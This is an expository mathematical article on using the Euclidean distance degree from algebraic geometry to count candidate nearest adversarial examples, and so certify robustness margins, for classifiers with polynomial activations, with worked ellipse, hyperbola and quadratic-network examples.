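# Counting nearest adversarial examples in polynomial neural networks with algebraic geometry

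## What is counted: nearest points, critical points and the ED degree

An adversarial example is an input that is close to a given input but that a neural network assigns to a different class. For instance, a classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel it after its pixels are changed by amounts too small to see. Anyone relying on the classifier would want to know the distance from an input to the nearest adversarial example. If that distance is 0.3, no change smaller than 0.3 can alter the predicted class, and a proof of this is a certificate of robustness for that input.

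The distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example is generally hard to find. A search may find a nearby adversarial example without showing whether a nearer one exists. For networks with polynomial activation functions, though, mathematics gives in advance the number of places where a search has to look. In these networks, the inputs at which two classes have equal scores are the solutions of a polynomial equation. Algebraic geometry is the branch of mathematics that studies such solution sets, and it has a developed theory of their nearest points. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) applied that theory to classifiers in *Algebraic Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They measure the difficulty of the problem by the Euclidean distance degree (ED degree), a whole number from the general study of nearest-point problems.

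A typical input has exactly one nearest adversarial example, whatever the ED degree is. The ED degree counts the candidates for that example, some of which have complex coordinates and so are not inputs.

### Scores, boundaries and polynomial networks

A classifier with n inputs and k classes assigns each input x the scores f₁(x), …, f_k(x), which machine-learning papers often call logits. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score, and the robustness margin of an input u is the Euclidean distance from u to the nearest point of that boundary. Every input closer to u than the margin has the same predicted class as u, because the scores vary continuously and so the highest-scoring class cannot change along the straight line from u to that input without a tie.

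Two class scores are tied at a boundary point, so the point is not strictly an adversarial example. But wherever the difference between the two scores has a non-zero gradient, the difference changes sign across the boundary, so an arbitrarily short step past the boundary reaches inputs of another class. "The nearest adversarial example" is therefore shorthand for the nearest boundary point.

Each hidden layer of a feed-forward network multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies an activation function to each coordinate. The most familiar activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A polynomial network uses a polynomial instead, usually t^d. Sums and products of polynomials are polynomials, so every score is a polynomial in the inputs, of degree d^s for s hidden layers. The set where two scores are equal is therefore the zero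 set of a single polynomial, called a hypersurface, which is a curve when there are two inputs.

In an example small enough to work through by hand, a network has two inputs, x and y, and two hidden neurons, which output (x/2)² and y². The score of class 1 is the sum of these outputs, and the score of class 2 is always 1. The classes tie on the ellipse x²/4 + y² = 1, which is 4 units wide and 2 units high. The network assigns inputs inside the ellipse to class 2 and inputs outside it to class 1.

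Polynomial activations are useful in encrypted inference, where a server runs a network on data that it cannot read. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) explains that CKKS, the standard encryption scheme for this purpose, supports only addition, multiplication and the rotation of arrays, so designers replace ReLU with a polynomial that approximates it over a fixed interval. *Decision-Aware Quadratic ReLU Replacement for HE-Friendly Inference* (2026) lists options from the plain square function to least-squares, Chebyshev and minimax fits. Apart from a little noise that the encryption adds, the result is a polynomial network, so its decision boundary is algebraic, while the original ReLU network's boundary is only piecewise algebraic.

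The two boundaries need not be close everywhere. The approximating polynomial grows without bound outside its interval. Kern and colleagues exploited this by using small perturbations to push a value inside the network out of range, which made up to 47% of an image classifier's outputs unusable. A margin for the original network therefore does not necessarily hold for its encrypted version.

### The critical equations

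Suppose the network assigns the input u to class c. Let c′ be another class, and let B(x) = f_c(x) − f_c′(x). The task is to find the point x nearest to u where B(x) = 0.

Suppose x is that point and the gradient ∇B(x) is not zero. A small step along the surface B = 0 is, to first order, perpendicular to ∇B(x). If the vector x − u had any component along the surface, a step in the opposite direction would bring x closer to u. So x − u has no such component, which means that it is a multiple of ∇B(x). Together with the condition that x lies on the surface, this gives the critical equations:

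x − u + λ∇B(x) = 0

B(x) = 0

The unknown λ is a Lagrange multiplier. The first line has one equation for each of the n inputs, so the system has n + 1 equations in n + 1 unknowns. If the network is polynomial, all of these equations are polynomial. A critical point is a solution x. Geometrically, it is a point where the line to u meets the boundary at a right angle.

The derivation assumed a non-zero gradient. At a singular point, such as a cusp or a crossing, the gradient is zero, so the point does not satisfy the critical equations unless it is u itself. The solutions can therefore leave out the nearest point. *The Euclidean Distance Degree of an Algebraic Variety* (Draisma, Horobeţ and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the ED degree, begins with the cardioid, a heart-shaped curve with one cusp. For inputs inside a certain smaller cardioid, the nearest point is the cusp, and the only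 real critical point is the point of the curve farthest from the input.

For a polynomial network with biases in its output layer, the decision boundary is singular only for exceptional choices of weights. The difference between two output biases enters B as an added constant, and for a given polynomial only finitely many values of that constant make the surface singular. A verifier can still encounter a singular boundary, for instance if training or design has pushed the boundary towards a crossing, and it then has to check the singular points separately.

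### Why the other classes drop out

With three or more classes, the equation f_c = f_c′ has solutions that are not on the decision boundary, because some third class scores higher than both. An exact formulation also requires f_i(x) ≤ f_c(x) for every remaining class i. Each of these k − 2 inequalities adds a multiplier, and the system grows from n + 1 to n + k − 1 equations and gains sign conditions.

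Alexandr and colleagues proved that leaving out the inequalities does not change the margin if class c has strictly the highest score at u.

At the point of the decision boundary nearest to u, c ties with another class for the highest score, because c alone has the highest score at every earlier point on the segment from u. Now let x\* be the point nearest to u among *all* points where c ties with some other class c\*, for the highest score or not. Dropping the inequalities that require the tie to be for the highest score can only add points, so the distance from u to x\* is at most the margin. Suppose some class ℓ had a higher score than c at x\*. Then f_c − f_ℓ would be positive at u and negative at x\*, so it would be zero at some point z strictly between them on the segment. But c and ℓ would tie at z, which is closer to u than x\* is, contradicting the choice of x\*. So c and c\* tie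 for the highest score at x\*, which means x\* lies on the decision boundary. Its distance from u is therefore also at least the margin, so the two are equal.

If the boundary is empty, the network gives every input the same class, so there are no adversarial examples. The proof still holds if three classes tie at x\*, since it needs only that no class scores higher than c there.

The result does not give a correct distance for each rival class separately. Suppose there is one input x, three classes have scores 0, x − 2 and 3(x − 1), and the starting point is u = 0, where class 1 leads. Class 1 ties with class 2 at x = 2, but class 3 wins there with a score of 3, so x = 2 is not on the decision boundary. Class 1 ties with class 3 at x = 1, which is on the boundary. Solving the two problems gives distances of 2 and 1, and only the smaller is the distance from u to the boundary. A verifier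 for ten classes therefore solves nine systems and keeps the minimum, but each system has n + 1 equations instead of n + 9.

### Four counts on one ellipse

The critical equations hold at the nearest point, but also at every other local minimum of the distance, meaning a boundary point that is nearer to u than the boundary points around it, even if another part of the boundary is nearer still. They also hold at local maxima and saddle points, and because they are polynomial equations, they usually have complex solutions too. On a smooth boundary, this gives four counts, each no larger than the next: nearest points, local minima, real critical points, and complex critical points (including the real ones).

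For the ellipse and an input u = (p, q), the critical equations are

x(1 + λ/2) = p

y(1 + 2λ) = q

x²/4 + y² = 1

We start with the centre of the ellipse, (0, 0). Either x = 0, which gives the points (0, 1) and (0, −1), or λ = −2, which forces y = 0 and gives (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The first two points tie for nearest, at distance 1, and the other two are maxima of the distance, at 2.

If the input moves up to (0, 0.5), the top and bottom of the ellipse remain critical, at distances 0.5 and 1.5. With λ = −2, the second equation gives y = −1/6, and the third then gives x = ±√35/3, about ±1.97. These two points are the maxima, at distance about 2.08. The top is now the only nearest point, but the bottom is still a local minimum. A search that starts on the boundary anywhere below the two maxima (y < −1/6) and always moves to shorten the distance ends at the bottom and returns a distance three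 times the true margin.

The input (3, 0) lies outside the ellipse. Setting y = 0 gives (2, 0), at distance 1, and (−2, 0), at distance 5. If y ≠ 0, then λ = −1/2, which gives x = 4 and y² = 1 − 4 = −3, so y = ±i√3. The points (4, ±i√3) solve the critical equations, but they are not possible inputs because inputs have real coordinates.

| Input | Margin | Nearest points | Local minima | Real critical points | Complex critical points |
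|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Only the last column is the same for all three inputs. It gives no information about the margin, which is 1 in two rows and 0.5 in the other. Enlarging the whole picture tenfold would multiply every margin by ten without changing any of the counts.

As the input moves from the centre to (3, 0), two of the four real critical points become complex. For an input (p, 0), the choice λ = −1/2 gives these two points, with x = 4p/3 and y² = 1 − 4p²/9. They are real and distinct when p is below 1.5, meet at the end of the ellipse, (2, 0), when p = 1.5, and are complex when p is larger. In the plane, the inputs at which critical points merge form a curve called the ED discriminant, which separates the inputs with four real critical points from those with two.

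How common each case is depends on the distribution of the inputs. *Euclidean Distance Degrees in Macaulay2* (Huang and Rodriguez, 2026) uses the same ellipse as a test and cites an earlier computation by Draisma and colleagues, who drew 100,000 random inputs from a normal distribution and found an average of about 3.05 real critical points. Almost every input has either 2 or 4, so slightly more than half of those inputs had 4.

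Their own demonstration, with 100 inputs, gave an average of 3.41 real points per input, or 341 in total. That total should be even. The equations have real coefficients, so non-real solutions come in conjugate pairs, and removing pairs from four solutions leaves an even number of real ones for each input. At least one of the hundred counts must therefore be wrong. Counts from numerical software are less secure than counts from a proof, and Huang and Rodriguez do warn that their numerical methods can lose solutions.

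### How rare ties are

Every input (p, 0) with p strictly between −1.5 and 1.5 has two nearest points on the ellipse, (4p/3, ±√(1 − 4p²/9)). The centre is the case p = 0. No other input has more than one nearest point. The inputs with ties form a segment, which has no area, and shifting any of them up or down, however slightly, breaks the tie.

The medial axis is the set of inputs with more than one nearest point. *On the dimension of k-medial axis for arbitrary closed set* (Liang, 2024) recounts Paul Erdős's 1945 result that the medial axis of any closed set has measure zero, whether or not the set is defined by polynomials. An input drawn from any continuous density therefore has a unique nearest point with probability 1.

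According to *The tangent cone, the dimension and the frontier of a medial axis* (2020), the medial axis consists of exactly the points, away from the set itself, where the distance to the set is not differentiable. This distance never changes by more than the input moves, so by Rademacher's theorem it is differentiable almost everywhere, and the medial axis has measure zero. Liang sharpened this result by showing that inputs with k nearest points in general position form a set of dimension at most n − k + 1. The bound is therefore n − 1 for inputs with two nearest points and n − 2 for inputs with three nearest points that do not lie on one line.

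Unlike exact ties, near-ties are not rare in this sense. The input (0, 0.01) is at distance 0.99 from the top of the ellipse and 1.01 from the bottom. Its nearest adversarial example is unique, but a second one in the opposite direction is almost as close.

The uniqueness of the nearest point also depends on using Euclidean distance. Much work on adversarial examples instead measures a change by its largest coordinate (the maximum norm). In that norm, if the boundary is the line x = 1, every point (1, y) with y between −1 and 1 is a nearest point to the origin, at distance 1. Every other input off the line also has an interval of nearest points. *Algebraic Distance Optimization in Polyhedral Norms* (2026) works out cases of this kind, in which the medial axis has the full dimension of the input space.

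### The ED degree, and why it includes complex points

Draisma and colleagues define the ED degree for any variety, meaning the solution set of a system of polynomial equations. It is the number of complex critical points of the squared distance (x₁ − u₁)² + … + (x_n − u_n)² on the variety, excluding singular points, for a generic u. *Generic* means that the statement holds for all inputs except a set of measure zero whose points satisfy some polynomial equation.

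The definition makes sense only if the number of critical points is finite and is the same for every generic input. Finiteness follows from counting dimensions. A smooth point x of a hypersurface is critical for exactly those inputs that lie on the line through x perpendicular to the surface. The hypersurface has n − 1 dimensions and the line adds one, so the pairs of a critical point and its input form an n-dimensional set. The input space is also n-dimensional, so a typical input belongs to only finitely many pairs. Some special inputs have infinitely many critical points. For example, every point of a circle is critical when the input is the circle's centre. When an input has finitely many critical points, the ED degree is an upper bound on their number.

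A hyperplane has ED degree 1, so a linear classifier with two classes leaves a single candidate, the foot of the perpendicular from the input. The cardioid has ED degree 3. For the ellipse, the first two critical equations give x and y in terms of λ, and substituting them into the third gives

p²/(2 + λ)² + q²/(1 + 2λ)² = 1

Clearing the denominators turns this into an equation of degree four in λ. It has four distinct complex roots for generic p and q, and each root gives one critical point, so the ED degree is 4.

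The count includes complex points so that each boundary has a single number. For example, the equation t² = a has two complex solutions for every a except 0, but it has two real solutions when a is positive and none when a is negative. Similarly, the real count for the ellipse changes from input to input, while the complex count depends only on the ellipse.

The complex solutions are also counted for a computational reason. Homotopy continuation is a numerical method that finds all isolated solutions of a polynomial system by deforming a system already solved into the one of interest. It has to follow solutions through the complex numbers because real solutions can merge and become complex along the way. The complex count is the number of solutions the method has to find to guarantee that the nearest real one is among them. This is why Alexandr and colleagues use the ED degree to measure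 how hard exact verification is, although they want only a single real point.

Distance loses its ordinary meaning at the complex points because Draisma and colleagues keep the polynomial formula for squared distance instead of using the usual length of a complex vector. For example, the squared distance from the input (3, 0) to (4, i√3) is 1² + (i√3)² = 1 − 3 = −2. After solving for the critical points, a verifier discards the non-real ones and compares the distances of the rest to find the minimum.

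### A different ED degree for the same networks

Several papers on polynomial networks compute a different ED degree, which concerns training rather than adversarial examples. They fix the architecture and let the weights vary, so that the functions the network can express form a set inside the space of all polynomials of the right degree, with the coefficients as coordinates. *On the Geometry and Optimization of Polynomial Convolutional Networks* (2024) explains that training, in an idealised form, means finding the member of this set nearest to a target function. The ED degree of the set counts the complex critical points of this minimisation problem. For networks with one hidden layer and no biases, *On the Euclidean Distance Degree of Shallow Polynomial Networks* (Graziani, 2026) proves that this count is a polynomial in the number of outputs once there are enough of them. The count also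 depends on how one measures distance between functions, as *On the Euclidean Distance Degree of Quadratic Two-Neuron Neural Networks* (Graziani, 2025) illustrates numerically. For robustness, the weights are fixed, the points are inputs, and the distance is the ordinary one between them. The two kinds of ED degree can differ for closely related networks. With three inputs, two hidden neurons and squares as activations, Huang and Rodriguez found an ED degree of 13 for the set of functions with one output and a generic choice of distance. For a two-class network with the same inputs and hidden layer, and with biases, the decision boundary is typically a cylinder over an ellipse or a hyperbola, and its ED degree is 4.

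## Quadratic networks: a case that can be solved completely

If a network has one hidden layer and uses squaring as its activation function, the difference B between two class scores is a quadratic polynomial. The critical equations then reduce to one polynomial equation in λ, whatever the input dimension, and the degree of that equation is the ED degree for almost every input. The ellipse in the previous section is an example. A hyperbola shows more clearly how the number of critical points is and isn't related to the margin.

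### A network whose boundary is a hyperbola

Alexandr and colleagues, in the version of their paper titled *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes. The hidden neurons output (x + 2y)² and (3x + y + 1)². The score of class 1 is twice the first output plus the second, plus 2. The score of class 2 is the first output plus twice the second, plus 1. Subtracting the second score from the first gives

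B(x, y) = (x + 2y)² − (3x + y + 1)² + 1 = −8x² − 2xy + 3y² − 6x − 2y

The boundary B = 0 is a hyperbola centred at (−0.4, 0.2), with a left and a right branch. The branches are about 0.70 apart at their closest. The network assigns inputs between the branches to class 1 and inputs beyond either branch to class 2.

Alexandr and colleagues found with the computer algebra system Macaulay2 that this boundary has ED degree 4. They also computed its ED discriminant, the set of inputs at which critical points merge. It is the zero set of a degree-6 polynomial in the two input coordinates. That degree agrees with the formula 3d(d − 1) that Draisma and colleagues give for a general plane curve of degree d. Geometers in the 19th century studied the ED discriminant of a plane curve under the name *evolute*.

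The discriminant of the hyperbola consists of two separate curves, each with one cusp. The left curve opens to the left from its cusp near (−1.67, 0.09), and the right curve opens to the right from its cusp near (0.87, 0.31). Inputs inside either opening, such as (−10, 0) and (10, 0), have four real critical points. Inputs between the two curves, such as (0, 0), have two real critical points and two complex ones. Far from the centre, the curves run perpendicular to the asymptotes of the hyperbola, so about 35% of directions from the centre lead into the regions with four real critical points.

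The algorithm for computing the discriminant works in principle for boundaries of any degree. It starts from the critical equations, whose partial derivatives with respect to x and λ form a square matrix, the Jacobian. Where the Jacobian is invertible, the implicit function theorem implies that a critical point moves smoothly as the input moves and stays apart from the others. Two critical points can therefore merge only where the determinant of the Jacobian is zero. The algorithm adds this condition to the critical equations, removes solutions that come from singular points of the boundary, and eliminates x and λ, leaving a condition on the input alone.

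When the boundary is a plane curve, an input is on the discriminant if it lies on the perpendicular to the boundary at some point, on the side towards which the boundary curves, and its distance from that point equals the radius of curvature there.

### An input on the discriminant

The input (−2, 0) lies on the left curve of the discriminant. The network assigns it to class 2, by 55 to 35. For this input, eliminating x and y from the critical equations leaves

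(5λ + 1)²(20λ² − 4λ − 1) = 0

The squared factor is the sign that two critical points have merged. Each root gives one point:

| λ | Critical point | Distance from (−2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (double root) | (−0.8, 0.4) | 1.265 |
| −0.145 | (−0.832, −0.374) | 1.226 |
| 0.345 | (−0.048, 0.214) | 1.964 |

The nearest point is a simple root on the lower half of the left branch, distinct from the merged point, and it neither merges nor disappears when the input crosses the discriminant. The margin is about 1.13 at (−1.9, 0), which has two real critical points, and about 1.32 at (−2.1, 0), which has four. It rises smoothly between these inputs, passing through 1.226.

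The merged point is not a local minimum of the distance. It splits into a local minimum and a local maximum when the input moves left from (−2, 0), and into two complex critical points when the input moves right. With the input at (−2, 0), the distance decreases along the boundary in one direction from the merged point and increases in the other, as t³ does at zero. The same happens at every ordinary point of the discriminant of a plane curve, so the nearest point is never part of such a merger. The merged point can be the nearest only at a cusp of the discriminant, where three critical points merge.

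Aragón-Artacho, Bauschke and López-Pastor (2025) give a complete proof for parabolas in *Projection onto the Parabola*. They derive a formula for the nearest point on any parabola by solving a cubic equation for the critical points. If the cubic has a double root and a separate simple root, they show that the double root "cannot even be a local minimizer", so the simple root gives the nearest point. If the cubic has three distinct real roots, the outer two give local minima, and the one farther from the middle root gives the nearest point. The two tie only when the input is on the parabola's axis of symmetry. For y = x², ties occur at every point on the axis above (0, 1/2), the cusp of the discriminant.

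The hyperbola behaves the same way. Its long axis of symmetry, the line through the two cusps, passes through (−2, 0.056), just above the input in the table. When the input crosses the axis there, the nearest point jumps from about (−0.80, −0.28) to about (−0.88, 0.60), although the number of real critical points stays at four. Ties also occur along the other axis of symmetry, whose points are equally far from both branches. Inputs on that axis and just to either side of it have two real critical points.

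So a map of the discriminant shows where the number of real candidates changes, but not where the nearest adversarial example switches from one candidate to another, and crossing the discriminant need not disturb the margin. Draisma and colleagues make the related remark that, in many applications, guaranteeing a unique nearest point requires excluding a hypersurface strictly larger than the ED discriminant.

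### One equation for any number of inputs

For n inputs, the score difference has the form

B(x) = xᵀAx + bᵀx + c

where A is a symmetric n × n matrix, b is a vector and c is a number. For the hyperbola above, A has the rows (−8, −1) and (−1, 3). Alexandr and colleagues proved a formula for the ED degree of every such boundary, with one exception that I come to below the table.

The proof begins by choosing better coordinates. Rotations and shifts of the coordinate system don't change distances, so they don't change the ED degree. With axes along the eigenvectors of A, the cross terms disappear and each coordinate x_i has a square term σ_i x_i², where σ_i is an eigenvalue. If σ_i is not zero, a shift removes the linear term in x_i. If some eigenvalues are zero, linear terms may survive in those coordinates, but a further rotation combines them into a single term gy, and a shift in y then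 absorbs the constant. Every quadratic boundary therefore has one of these forms:

- σ₁x₁² + … + σ_m x_m² + S = 0, with S ≠ 0
- σ₁x₁² + … + σ_m x_m² + gy = 0, with g ≠ 0
- σ₁x₁² + … + σ_m x_m² = 0

In the first form, the critical equations give x_i = u_i/(1 + 2λσ_i). Coordinates with the same eigenvalue have the same denominator, so their terms combine. Let μ₁, …, μ_r be the *distinct* non-zero eigenvalues, and let w_j be the sum of u_i² over the coordinates with eigenvalue μ_j. Substituting into the equation of the boundary gives

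μ₁w₁/(1 + 2λμ₁)² + … + μ_r w_r/(1 + 2λμ_r)² + S = 0

Multiplying by all r denominators, each of which is squared, gives a polynomial equation in λ. Its highest power comes from S times the product of the denominators, so its degree is 2r.

In the second form, the critical equation for y gives y = v − λg, where v is the input's own y-coordinate. The expression gv − λg² replaces the constant S and adds one power of λ, so the degree is 2r + 1. The third form has no constant. After clearing denominators, each remaining term contains all but one of the squared denominators as factors, so the degree is 2r − 2.

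Because each w_j enters the equation linearly, with a coefficient that is never zero, Sard's theorem implies that the roots are distinct for almost every input. Each root gives exactly one critical point, so the degree in λ equals the ED degree.

Alexandr and colleagues tell the forms apart without changing coordinates. They put A, b/2 and c together into a symmetric matrix M with n + 1 rows, in which b/2 is the last column and the last row and c is the corner entry. The rank of M exceeds the rank of A by 1 in the first form, by 2 in the second and by 0 in the third. For two inputs, this gives:

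| Boundary | Example | Rank of A | Rank of M | r | ED degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipse | x²/4 + y² = 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Hyperbola | xy = 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Parabola | y = x² | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Circle | x² + y² = 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Crossing lines | xy = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Parallel lines | x² = 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The exception is a doubled line, such as x² = 0, or in higher dimensions a doubled hyperplane. Here r = 1 and both ranks are 1, so the formula gives 0, but the set of solutions is an ordinary line, whose ED degree is 1. The formula fails because the gradient of x² is zero everywhere on the line, which leaves the critical equations without solutions. Draisma and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring, in effect, that the defining polynomial have no repeated factor. The exception is fairly harmless for a classifier, because a score difference that is a perfect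 square never changes sign. The two classes tie on the line, and the classifier picks the same class on both sides of it.

For a hyperbola, a verifier can find the right root without computing the other three. *Projections onto hyperbolas or bilinear constraint sets in Hilbert spaces* covers hyperbolas with perpendicular asymptotes.

 

That 2021 paper proves that if the input is on neither axis of symmetry, exactly one root λ keeps all the denominators 1 + 2λσ_i positive, and that this root gives the nearest point. The same argument works for the network above. Its denominators are both positive for λ between about −0.162 and 0.062, and −0.145 is the only root in the earlier table that lies in that range. Semidefinite programming extends this shortcut to quadratic networks with many inputs.

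### Where the missing critical points go

The circle, the parabola and the line pair all have fewer critical points than the ellipse, but they lose them in different ways.

As an ellipse becomes rounder, its discriminant shrinks towards the centre. For a fixed input away from the centre, two of the four critical points are eventually complex, and they move off to infinity as the ellipse turns into a circle. The other two become the nearest and farthest points of the circle. The centre is the only real input that does not have exactly two critical points, because every point of the circle is critical there. *Infinite Euclidean Distance Discriminants* (2025) studies inputs with infinitely many critical points and gives an algorithm for finding them.

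The circle's low count depends on the units of the inputs. Doubling the scale of one input turns the circle into an ellipse and raises the count from 2 to 4. *Pure and Spurious Critical Points* (2019) explains that a linear change of coordinates has the same effect on the ED degree as changing how distance is measured. Rescaling a classifier's input features may therefore change the ED degree of its boundary, even if the classifier makes the same decisions as before.

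When an ellipse stretches into a parabola, one critical point goes to infinity with the far end of the ellipse. When the curve becomes a pair of crossing lines, two critical points converge to the crossing, which doesn't count because it is a singular point.

Alexandr and colleagues obtain a line pair by changing the biases of their hyperbola network. The hidden neurons now output (x + 2y + 1)² and (3x + y + 2)², and the output biases are equal. The score difference is a difference of two squares, so it factors:

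B(x, y) = (y − 2x − 1)(4x + 3y + 3)

The two candidates are the feet of the perpendiculars from the input to the two boundary lines. They coincide only if the input is the point where the lines cross, (−0.6, −0.2), so the discriminant reduces to that point. The inputs equally far from both candidates still form two lines, which bisect the angles between the boundary lines.

### The weights at which the count drops

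The ED discriminant is a set of inputs for one fixed network. Alexandr and colleagues also introduce the *parameter discriminant*, which is a set of weights: those for which the ED degree of the boundary is lower than for generic weights. For a quadratic network with n inputs, the generic value is 2n if there are at least n hidden neurons. By the theorem, the ED degree reaches 2n exactly when A has n distinct non-zero eigenvalues and M is invertible. The parameter discriminant is therefore the zero set of a product:

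Δ = det(A) · det(M) · Disc(A)

Here Disc(A) is the discriminant of the characteristic polynomial of A, which is zero exactly when A has a repeated eigenvalue. The factor det(A) is zero when A has a zero eigenvalue, in which case the boundary is flat in some direction or bends like a parabola. If A is invertible, det(M) is zero exactly when the boundary has a singular point.

The condition on the number of hidden neurons is needed because each hidden neuron contributes a matrix of rank one to A. With h < n hidden neurons, A has rank at most h, so det(A) = 0 for every choice of weights and the formula would class every network as exceptional. For example, a network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden neurons has a generic ED degree of 200, but Δ is zero for all its weights. Finding the weights that are really exceptional requires applying the formula within the 100-dimensional space that the hidden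 weight vectors span.

With exactly as many hidden neurons as inputs, the factors have a direct meaning in terms of the network. Write the score difference as

B(x) = α₁(w₁·x + b₁)² + … + α_n(w_n·x + b_n)² + β

where α_j is the difference between the two output weights of neuron j, and β is the difference between the two output biases. If W is the matrix with rows w₁, …, w_n, then

det(A) = α₁ ⋯ α_n · det(W)²

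det(M) = β · det(A)

For the hyperbola network, α₁ = 1, α₂ = −1, det(W) = −5 and β = 1, so both determinants are −25. The count drops if the output biases are equal, if some hidden neuron has the same weight in both scores, if the hidden weight vectors are linearly dependent, or if A has a repeated eigenvalue.

The second formula also shows that a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons can't have a parabola as its boundary. A parabola needs det(A) = 0 and det(M) ≠ 0, which is impossible if det(M) is a multiple of det(A). Alexandr and colleagues nevertheless include the parabola in their discussion of these networks. A parabola boundary requires a third hidden neuron. For instance, x² + y equals x² + (y + 1)²/4 − (y − 1)²/4, a combination of three squares.

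Circles are rarer than the other exceptional boundaries. If the quadratic part of B is a₁x² + a₂xy + a₃y², then Disc(A) is (a₁ − a₃)² + a₂². For real weights this is zero only if a₁ = a₃ and a₂ = 0, which is two conditions instead of one. In a two-dimensional slice through the space of coefficients, singular boundaries typically form curves, while circles are isolated points. A network whose weights change gradually during training may well cross one of the curves, for example when β changes sign, but will almost never hit a circle by chance. The count is lower only at the instant of crossing and is 4 on both sides of the curve.

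### Can training make the boundary simpler?

Alexandr and colleagues suggest using the parameter discriminant during training to favour networks that are easier to verify. They tested this on XOR data, in which the class depends on whether the two inputs have the same sign. The pair of lines xy = 0 separates the classes, but no single line does. They trained a quadratic network once with the ordinary loss and once with an added penalty of 0.1 · det(M)². With the penalty, the boundary moved towards the line pair, and they report that the ED degree fell from 4 to 2.

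The movement of the boundary is plausible, but the drop in the ED degree doesn't follow from it. For a boundary close to this line pair, A has two distinct non-zero eigenvalues, so the ED degree is 2 only if det(M) is exactly zero. A boundary xy = ε has ED degree 4 for every ε other than zero, however small. For ε = 0.01 and the input (2, 1), the four critical points are all real:

| Critical point | Distance from (2, 1) | As ε shrinks to 0 |
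|---|---|---|
| (1.998, 0.005) | 0.995 | moves to (2, 0) |
| (0.010, 0.979) | 1.990 | moves to (0, 1) |
| (0.066, 0.151) | 2.112 | moves to the crossing |
| (−0.074, −0.135) | 2.364 | moves to the crossing |

A solver that must find every critical point still has to find four. The last two may be harder to compute than before, because they move closer together and their multipliers λ, here about 12.8 and −15.3, grow without limit.

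A squared penalty generally stops short of zero because its own pull vanishes there. Suppose that det(A) has a fixed value κ, that the ordinary loss is smallest at β = β₀, and that near this value it behaves like (k/2)(β − β₀)² for some k > 0. Adding the penalty 0.1κ²β² moves the minimum to

β = kβ₀/(k + 0.2κ²)

This is closer to zero than β₀ is, but it is zero only if β₀ is zero. That could happen with perfectly symmetric XOR data, since swapping the classes by a reflection leaves the data unchanged and so gives no reason for β to be positive rather than negative. In that case, the boundary would be singular even without the penalty.

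The penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. Halving B does not move the boundary, but with two inputs it divides det(M) by 8 and the penalty by 64. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by shrinking the scores without simplifying the boundary, although shrinking them usually increases the ordinary loss.

A penalty on the absolute value of β, similar to the lasso in statistics, can hold β at exactly zero with a suitable optimiser. With two inputs and two hidden neurons, it is simpler to make β zero by setting the output biases equal, either from the start or after training. If α₁ and α₂ have opposite signs and the hidden weight vectors are independent, the boundary is then exactly a pair of crossing lines, and the margin is the distance to the nearer line. Making the biases equal after training changes the predicted class only for inputs whose score difference was no larger than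 β in absolute value, but the resulting margins hold for the modified network, not the original one.

For larger networks, making the boundary singular lowers the ED degree very little. With 100 inputs and at least as many hidden neurons, it falls from the generic value of 200 to 198 if the eigenvalues stay distinct and non-zero. Repeated eigenvalues can lower it more, because it falls by 2 each time two distinct eigenvalues become equal. If all 100 are equal, the boundary is a sphere with ED degree 2, but few classification problems have a sphere as a good boundary.

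A lower count also does not guarantee a larger margin. Suppose the XOR inputs are the four corners (±1, ±1). The crossing lines xy = 0 separate the classes, and every corner is at distance 1 from them. The parallel lines x + y = 1 and x + y = −1 also separate the classes, and a network can produce them with only one hidden neuron. Both boundaries have ED degree 2, but every corner is only about 0.71 from the parallel lines.

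## Networks of higher degree: how the count grows with width and depth

A quadratic network with one hidden layer and n inputs has an ED degree of at most 2n. With a cubic activation function or a second hidden layer, the ED degree can grow exponentially with n. Alexandr and colleagues proved exact formulas for three kinds of network and computed the ED degree numerically for several others. All these results build on the ED degree of a generic polynomial, which is easiest to see with two inputs.

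### Curves of degree d

Suppose the boundary is a curve B(x, y) = 0 of degree d, and write B_x and B_y for the partial derivatives of B. At a critical point, the vector from the input (p, q) to (x, y) is parallel to the gradient (B_x, B_y). Two vectors in the plane are parallel when their determinant is zero:

(x − p)B_y − (y − q)B_x = 0

The derivatives have degree d − 1, so this equation has degree d. It replaces the two equations that contained λ, which leaves two equations of degree d in two unknowns. By Bézout's theorem, two curves of degree d with no common piece meet at d² points, if we count complex points, multiplicities and points at infinity, where parallel lines meet. A plane curve of degree d therefore has an ED degree of at most d², which is 1 for a line, 4 for a conic and 9 for a cubic.

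The count is lower than d² if some of the intersections are at infinity or at singular points of the boundary. At infinity, only the terms of degree d matter. If T is their sum, the two equations become T = 0 and xT_y − yT_x = 0. Euler's identity for homogeneous polynomials also gives xT_x + yT_y = dT = 0. The last two equations are linear in T_x and T_y, with determinant x² + y². So an intersection at infinity requires either T_x = T_y = 0, which means that T has a repeated factor, or x² + y² = 0.

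This explains why some critical points of the parabola and the circle in the previous section go to infinity. The parabola y = x² has T = x², which has a repeated factor, and the circle has T = x² + y².

### The generic formula

For a hypersurface of degree d in n dimensions, Draisma and colleagues give the upper bound

d · (1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + … + (d − 1)^(n−1))

and show that generic hypersurfaces attain it. With n = 2 the bound is d · (1 + d − 1) = d², as before.

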